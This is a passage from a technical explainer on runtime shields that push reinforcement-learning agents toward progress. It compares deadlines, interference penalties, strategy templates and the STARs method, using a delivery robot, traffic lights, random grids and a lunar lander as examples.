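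The standard algorithm counts a state as winning if the system can make progress towards its goal or can forever prevent the environment from behaving as assumed. Roughly, the new algorithm accepts the second case only while some path to the system's goal remains open, so that the environment's moves can still lead there. Nook has no path to Goal, so a shield built from the new winning region would block *hide*. It would still permit *back*, because both the robot's goal and the environment's remain reachable after the robot retreats from the door.

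In tests on five mazes, the standard algorithm's strategies blocked the obstacle every time. The new algorithm's strategies never did, but they were much larger and took about ten times as long to compute. In a maze with 20 goals for each player, the new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced a strategy with 5,799 states, compared with 21 seconds and 64 states for the standard one. Majumdar and colleagues then let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that the robot could not block it. For the same maze, the standard strategy now had 3,926 states and the new one 6,000, which suggests that the standard algorithm's earlier strategies were small mainly because they avoided the task. For both algorithms, the worst-case number of steps grows with the square of the number of states.

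A designer can also avoid the problem by using only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. Chatterjee and colleagues impose this condition on the assumptions they compute. Bloem and colleagues consider a similar condition rather strong. In the maze, for example, the assumption about the obstacle is reasonable but does not meet the condition, because the robot can stand in the obstacle's way. For safety assumptions, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposes computing the positions from which the system can make them false, so the designer can compare these positions with what was intended.

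Non-conflicting strategies leave the environment some way to meet its assumptions, but the real environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left cell to recharge before it can go on to the upper right cell. Their robot moves into the middle passage as soon as the obstacle is in the upper row, and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right cell. In the model the obstacle can always do that, but the real obstacle has to go back down first, and the robot is in its way.

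## Shields that force progress

A shield that only keeps the goal reachable lets the delivery robot wait at Depot at every step. To get the robot moving, a shield has to overrule harmless waits, and it will sometimes overrule a robot that was about to leave anyway. Designers therefore need a rule for when the shield should step in. They can set a deadline, penalize interference, or make the useful action more likely each time the robot passes it up.

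### Setting a deadline

Suppose the designer knows that the door always opens by the third consecutive try, and requires a delivery within 10 steps. In the worst case the robot needs one step to reach Door and then three tries, so it must leave Depot with at least four steps left. A shield for this deadline permits six waits and then only *go*.

To compute it, the designer needs a model that records time. Alshiekh and colleagues build the safety game as a product of the environment model and an automaton for the specification, so each game state pairs a model state with an automaton state. The automaton counts the steps left, and the model also records how many tries in a row have failed. The robot can be at Depot, at Nook, or at Door after zero, one or two failed tries. Each of these five positions can occur with 1 to 10 steps left, which makes 50 states. Goal, Crash and a new bad state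 for a missed deadline bring the total to 53, compared with five in the original model.

| Position | Steps needed at worst | Permitted with 5 or more steps left | Permitted with fewer steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | *wait*, *go* | *go*, with 4 left |
| Door, no failed try | 3 | *try*, *back* | *try*, with 3 or 4 left |
| Door, one failed try | 2 | *try*, *back* | *try*, with 2 to 4 left |
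| Door, two failed tries | 1 | *try*, *back* | *try*, with 1 to 4 left |

The shield blocks *hide* and *force* throughout. The robot can also spend its six spare steps on three round trips to Door, but the deadline ends this loop just as it ends a stall.

The model grows with the deadline, so a limit of 1,000 steps would need 5,003 states. Several deadlines running at once multiply the count. The surveillance drone has limits of seven and ten steps, and each counter can also be idle, so every position needs up to 8 × 11 = 88 combinations of counter values.

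The shield interferes only when it must, so it interferes late. A robot that always prefers waiting delivers after 8 to 10 steps, while one that leaves at once needs 2 to 4. Late interference also leaves no room for error in the model. If the door actually takes four tries, the robot that left after six waits misses its deadline, whereas one that left immediately would have had time for nine tries. A designer can add some slack by setting the shield's limit shorter than the task's deadline. With a limit of 8 steps and a deadline of 10, the shield permits four waits and leaves time for two extra tries.

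Many tasks repeat, so their deadlines have to repeat too. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) enforces bounded liveness requirements, which have the form "whenever p holds, q holds within t time units". A monitor starts a clock when p holds, stops it when q holds, and enters a bad state if the clock passes t. Each requirement needs only one clock, because the oldest unanswered p has the earliest deadline and a single q answers every pending p.

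Their architecture switches controllers rather than correcting single actions. It hands control from an unverified controller to a simple verified one whenever the system is about to leave the region where the verified controller provably meets the specification. The designer then has to verify only the simple one, which matters for systems whose positions and speeds vary continuously, such as the racing car in their case study.

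However, the proofs overestimate where the car might go, so the provable region is usually too small and control changes hands more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem while the system runs. After each hand-over, their method checks whether the verified controller could have handled the state the other controller was heading for. If so, it adds that state to the region and does not intervene there again. If not, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region.

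This all assumes that some deadline is achievable. If none is, as when the door may stay shut for any number of tries, the designer can accept a small risk of late delivery or limit the robot's actions instead of its delivery time, for example by allowing at most six waits and one retreat from the door per parcel. These limits are safety properties that the robot can always obey, since it can still *go* after six waits and still *try* after one retreat. In the probabilistic version, the robot then spends at most nine steps on anything other than trying and needs two tries on average, so it delivers with probability 1 and takes at most 11 steps on average. But to write such rules, the designer must already know that *go* and *try* are the actions that count as progress, and in a model with thousands of states, someone has to compute which actions do.

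### Pricing interference

A deadline requires a numerical limit, which the task may not specify. Könighofer and colleagues suggest replacing that limit with separate penalties for interference and violations. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) develops this approach for a traffic-light controller that minimises waiting time across a city. The shield has one penalty for poor performance, based for example on how unevenly cars queue at a junction, and another for interference, such as 1 for every command it changes. The designer includes both penalties in a Markov decision process, whose solution is the shield.

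A game gives a guarantee that does not depend on how the agent behaves. At each step the agent proposes an action, the shield keeps it or pays to change it, and chance determines the outcome. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the score of a shield is

λ × (average interference cost per step) + (1 − λ) × (average performance cost per step),

where both averages are over the long run. The shield's side tries to make the score small. Since the agent's policy is unknown, the designer treats the agent as an opponent who tries to make it large. An optimal shield for this game needs no memory beyond the state of the model, so it amounts to a table of states and proposed actions. Its cost while running is one look-up per step.

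This example uses the probabilistic version of the delivery robot, with a new parcel after each delivery, and assumes that the shield already blocks *hide* and *force*. Each step that the robot starts outside Goal adds 1 to the performance penalty, and each changed action adds 1 to the interference penalty. The shield may replace *wait* with *go*, *back* with *try*, or both.

| Replaced actions | Score against the worst agent |
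|---|---|
| None | 1 − λ |
| *wait* only | 1 − λ/2 |
| *back* only | At least 1 − λ |
| Both | 3/4 |

If the shield replaces nothing, the worst agent waits forever and incurs the performance cost at every step. If it replaces both, a delivery cycle takes four steps on average: one at Depot, two at Door and one at Goal. The shield corrects the worst agent on three of these steps, and the performance cost applies on the same three, so the score is 3/4 for any λ. Forcing progress is therefore optimal when λ is below 1/4, and doing nothing is optimal when λ is above 1/4.

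The optimal shield either overrules the first wait, as with λ = 0.2, or lets the robot wait forever, as with λ = 0.3, because the hundredth wait carries the same penalty as the first. A designer who wants the shield to allow some waits before it intervenes has to build that into the penalties, for instance by penalizing only waits after the sixth in a row. The model then needs a counter again, and the designer has to choose the threshold.

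Penalties suit tasks where performance worsens gradually. Experiments with this game used learned traffic-light controllers in a simulated road network, where queue lengths measure how badly a controller is doing at any moment. If the model caps each queue at five cars, a junction with four approaches has only 6⁴ = 1,296 states. The shields consistently improved the controllers, especially in traffic unlike their training traffic, and narrowed the differences between controllers trained with different settings. The shields could also give priority to public transport or guarantee that every waiting car eventually gets a green light, without any retraining of the controllers. However, a traffic light that changes slightly too early does little harm, so these results give little indication of what happens where an unnecessary correction does serious harm.

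### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck proposed a different way to describe progress in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). A shield in the usual sense lists the actions permitted now. A strategy template restricts infinite runs, by attaching conditions to particular actions:

- The agent never takes an unsafe action.
- The agent takes a co-live action only finitely often.
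- A live group is a set of actions, each with the state where it is available. If a run visits those states infinitely often, it takes actions from the group infinitely often.

In the notation of the previous section, the first condition is G ¬e and the second is FG ¬e, where e is the event that the agent takes a given action. For a live group H, the condition is GF(the agent is in a state of H) → GF(the agent takes an action of H). *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) adds conditional live groups, which apply only if the run visits a given set of states infinitely often.

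For repeated deliveries through the probabilistic door, the template has two unsafe actions, *hide* at Depot and *force* at Door, no co-live actions, and two live groups, one containing *go* at Depot and the other *try* at Door. Any robot that follows it delivers again and again with probability 1, by the same argument as in the fairness theorem for reach-avoid shields. Here, however, the robot has to be fair only towards *go* and *try*, and may drop *wait* and *back*.

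The template allows any finite number of waits before each trip and excludes only waiting forever. No list of permitted actions can express this, so no maximally permissive shield exists for the goal. Co-live actions avoid the same problem. In the earlier three-position game, a template marks the risky move as co-live instead of setting an arbitrary limit on its use.

Templates still exclude some successful strategies. Suppose the robot at Depot can also hand its parcel to a courier, who may deliver it or bring it back. Because the courier might bring back every parcel, a template that guarantees deliveries can rely only on *go*. The robot could instead give each new parcel to the courier and take *go* only if the parcel comes back. This strategy always delivers, provided the door opens. But if the courier delivers every parcel, the robot passes through Depot infinitely often without ever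 taking *go*, so it does not follow the template. A small example of this kind in the 2023 paper shows that live groups are not maximally permissive, even though they describe infinitely many winning strategies.

Computing a template takes little extra work. For a single recurring goal, the time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. For general parity games, the worst-case time is of the same order as for finding a single winning strategy. The computation uses only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities.

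### Raising the odds of the useful action

Five waits are compatible with a template, so the template does not specify what a shield should do after the fifth. STARs, the Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields of Anand and colleagues, address this by adjusting the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions.

Let p(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. The designer chooses an enforcement strength g > 0 and a threshold θ > 0. The shield first replaces each p(a) with a score:

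- 0 if a is unsafe;
- p(a) − g·c(a) if a is co-live, where c(a) is the number of times the agent has taken it;
- p(a) + g·c(H) if a belongs to a live group H, where c(H) is the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions;
- p(a) otherwise.

It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose share is at most θ and rescales again.

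Suppose a robot at Depot picks *wait* with probability 0.9 and *go* with probability 0.1, with g = 0.5 and θ = 0.05. After five waits, the score of *go* is 0.1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.6 and the score of *wait* is still 0.9, so the probability of *go* is 2.6/3.5, or about 0.74.

| Waits so far | Probability of *go* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 34 | 1 |

After 34 waits, the share of *wait* is 0.9/18 = 0.05. This no longer exceeds the threshold, so the shield removes *wait* and forces the robot to go. With these settings, no policy can wait more than 38 times in a row.

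The robot in the table will practically never reach that point. The chance that it waits 34 times is less than one in 10³¹. On average it leaves after 1.8 waits, compared with nine without the shield. The robot would leave with probability 1 even without a threshold, but the threshold sets a fixed upper limit on the number of waits.

The threshold can also temporarily delay progress. Suppose the policy picks *go* with probability 0.03 and g is 0.01. The share of *go* starts below θ, so the shield removes *go* and makes the robot wait. The counter lifts *go* above the threshold only after three waits. A designer who chooses a large θ to get a firm limit may therefore delay an agent that would have progressed by itself.

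### What the theorems promise

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy always follows the template. Runs that start in the winning region therefore meet the specification, either always or with probability 1, depending on the kind of template the designer computed. The theorem covers every requirement that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. It assumes that the policy gives every available action a positive probability, which a designer can ensure by adding a small amount of randomness to any policy.

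The proof treats the three conditions separately. Unsafe actions have score zero. A co-live action has a score of zero or less once the agent has taken it 1/g times, so with g = 0.5 the agent can take it at most twice. In a live group, the counter grows until every action outside the group falls to the threshold, and the agent has to choose from the group. The shield therefore imposes finite limits, as any shield for liveness must, but the designer sets them through g and θ and can change them at any moment. For example, a robot could run with a small g on an ordinary day and a large one after an alarm.

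The shield cannot achieve minimal interference in the strict sense, because it already adjusts the odds after a single wait. Anand and colleagues prove a statistical substitute. For any number of steps and any tolerance, some positive g and θ make every history of that length that could still lead to success as likely under the shield as without it, to within the tolerance. A designer can therefore leave the first thousand steps almost undisturbed, but no single g does this for every length, since even a small g must eventually get a robot that keeps waiting to move.

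Anand and colleagues also prove that, with suitable g and θ, the shielded policy's discounted reward comes as close as desired to that of the original policy, provided the specification can be met from every state. The original delivery model does not satisfy this condition, because the specification cannot be met from Nook or Crash. They suggest training the policy behind a shield that keeps it inside the winning region, which here leaves Depot, Door and Goal.

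This closeness can come from postponing the task. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delivery reward of 3, waiting forever is worth 0 to the earlier robot and setting out immediately is worth −0.18. A shield that makes it set out after 20 waits reduces the loss to 0.02, because discounting shrinks later losses. The robot's reward is then nearly optimal, but the parcel arrives 20 steps later.

That does not work for average reward per step, so the second result needs a stronger condition. The agent must be able to meet the specification from every state and also get from any state to any other. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every wait at Depot and nothing for other actions, and a delivery and the way back take four steps on average. A robot that delivers once every 400 steps earns 0.99 per step and still delivers infinitely often. If it could not return from Goal, it would earn nothing after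 its first delivery, and its long-run average would be 0.

Anand and colleagues point out that, under this second condition, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already meets the specification with probability 1 without a shield. This is close to the fairness theorem for reach-avoid shields. Where the average-reward result applies, the agent would therefore finish the task eventually even without STARs, which make visits to the goal earlier and more frequent and limit the delay.

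### How often the robot can deliver

A larger g brings the robot to Goal more often, up to a limit. The 2025 preprint by Anand and colleagues claims that suitable parameters achieve any frequency up to 1, which would mean being at the goal at every step. But the delivery robot has to pass through Depot and Door between deliveries, so it is at Goal on at most every third step. The version in the May 2026 AAMAS proceedings claims only frequencies up to 1/|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For Depot, Door and Goal this is 1/3, which is the robot's maximum.

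In this example the shield does not reach even a delivery frequency of 1/3. Suppose that the door always opens and that *try* is the only action at Door, so the theorem's conditions hold. The counter for *go* returns to zero each time the robot leaves Depot. When the robot comes back, the shield adds nothing to *go*, so the robot waits with its own probability of 0.9. A very large g can make *go* practically certain only after that first wait. The robot therefore waits at least 0.9 times per delivery on average and delivers every 3.9 steps at best, a frequency of about 0.26. With g = 0.5 it delivers every 4.8 steps. Changing the threshold does not help, because any θ high enough to remove *wait* on arrival would also remove *go*.

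The error seems to be in the preprint's proof, which shows that the counter of a live group never exceeds some number K and concludes that the agent takes an action from the group within K visits. The counter is zero on the first visit, so the shield may not force the action until visit K + 1. The error affects only the highest frequencies. A larger g still means more frequent deliveries, as the experiments also showed.

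### Grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues generated 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. Each grid had a region with rewards and a separate region that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The robot's policy maximised average reward and ignored the second region. They added the shield and recorded 100,000 steps on each grid. As g increased, the robot visited the required region more often and earned less. The effect was stronger on the 189 grids where the two regions were far apart than on the 194 where they were close, as one would expect, since longer trips leave less time for earning.

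Anand and colleagues compared the shield with a naive baseline that makes the policy more random, much like taking one random step in ten. For a similar reward, STARs produced many more visits to the region, and the baseline's visits stayed very low. Random steps lead the robot to the region only by chance, while the live groups make the actions that lead there more likely. However, the two curves may describe different sets of grids, because for each level of reward the researchers averaged over the grids where a method came that close to the maximum.

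The second test used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together. The shield had to ensure that they kept producing soups of a given kind. The test mainly measured how computing the shield scales. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and the computation took about an hour and was done once, before deployment.

For the third test, Anand and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to touch down safely, though not necessarily on its pad. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but they computed the shield from a 60 × 60 grid of positions, crudely assuming that each command moves the lander one cell. They ran 200 landings with each setting.

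| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but did not direct it towards the pad. Successful landings took longer with the safety shield than without a shield, and were fastest with STARs. The theorems do not cover this test because the grid does not accurately model how the lander moves. Even with a well-chosen g, 13 percent of the landings missed the pad. The test suggests that a rough model can be enough to point an agent towards its goal, though it would not be an acceptable basis for a safety guarantee.

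None of these tests compares STARs with another shield for liveness. The closest earlier tool, which penalizes interference in a quantitative game, was not publicly available to Anand and colleagues. They did not test a deadline shield either, so it is unknown how the three methods rank on a realistic task.

### One robot under each shield

For a rough comparison, the table shows the calculated average number of times the delivery robot waits before it first leaves Depot, when it picks *go* one time in ten and when it almost never picks it.

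| Shield | *go* one time in ten | *go* almost never |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal reachable | 9 | Practically for ever |
| Deadline of 10 steps | 4.2 | 6 |
| Priced interference, λ below 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Priced interference, λ above 1/4 | 9 | Practically for ever |
| STARs, g = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

None of these shields interferes with a robot that always leaves at once. They cause problems for a patient robot that has a good reason to wait, such as a second robot in the corridor that the model leaves out. The deadline shield does not intervene for six steps, then forces the robot out regardless. STARs start to push after the first wait, but with moderate probability, and a smaller g makes them gentler. With g = 0.01, the first robot waits 6.1 times on average, but the limit on consecutive waits rises from 34 to 1,700.

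Fewer interventions do not always mean a lower cost. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested this in a simulated cruise control, where a safety shield could choose among several safe substitutes for an unsafe action. Compared with choosing at random, choosing substitutes to minimise interventions reduced them by 15 percent but raised the driving cost by 4 percent. Choosing them to minimise cost lowered it by 5 percent but increased interventions by 29 percent. An agent trained behind the shield had a cost 39 percent below that of the random choice. Training may also help with progress, since an agent that trains with a deadline and can observe the steps left can learn to use its spare steps well instead of being pushed out of Depot at the last moment.

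The methods also need different knowledge. A deadline requires a worst-case limit on how long the environment can delay the agent, which an engineer may know for a door but rarely for a crowd. Penalties require transition probabilities and a weight λ, and in the example, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 changed a strict shield into no shield at all. Templates need neither probabilities nor a time limit, but like a reach-avoid shield, they need a model with correct transitions. Anand and colleagues note that if the transitions are uncertain, the model used for safety would have to include every transition that might exist, and the model used for liveness only those that certainly exist. They leave building such models, along with a measure of interference, to future work.

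Templates have an advantage when requirements change or come from different teams. Anand and colleagues combine the templates of several specifications into one, even while the agent is running, and the guarantee carries over if the agent is in the region where it can still meet all of them. The combined template must pass a local test, which requires every state to have an action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every state with actions in a live group to have such an action from that group. In the delivery robot example, where two teams' separate shields left no permitted action at Door, the combined template would fail this test at Door, and the designers would learn of the conflict before the robot set out. If an action permanently stops working, the designer marks it as unsafe and resolves any resulting conflicts, without retraining the policy.
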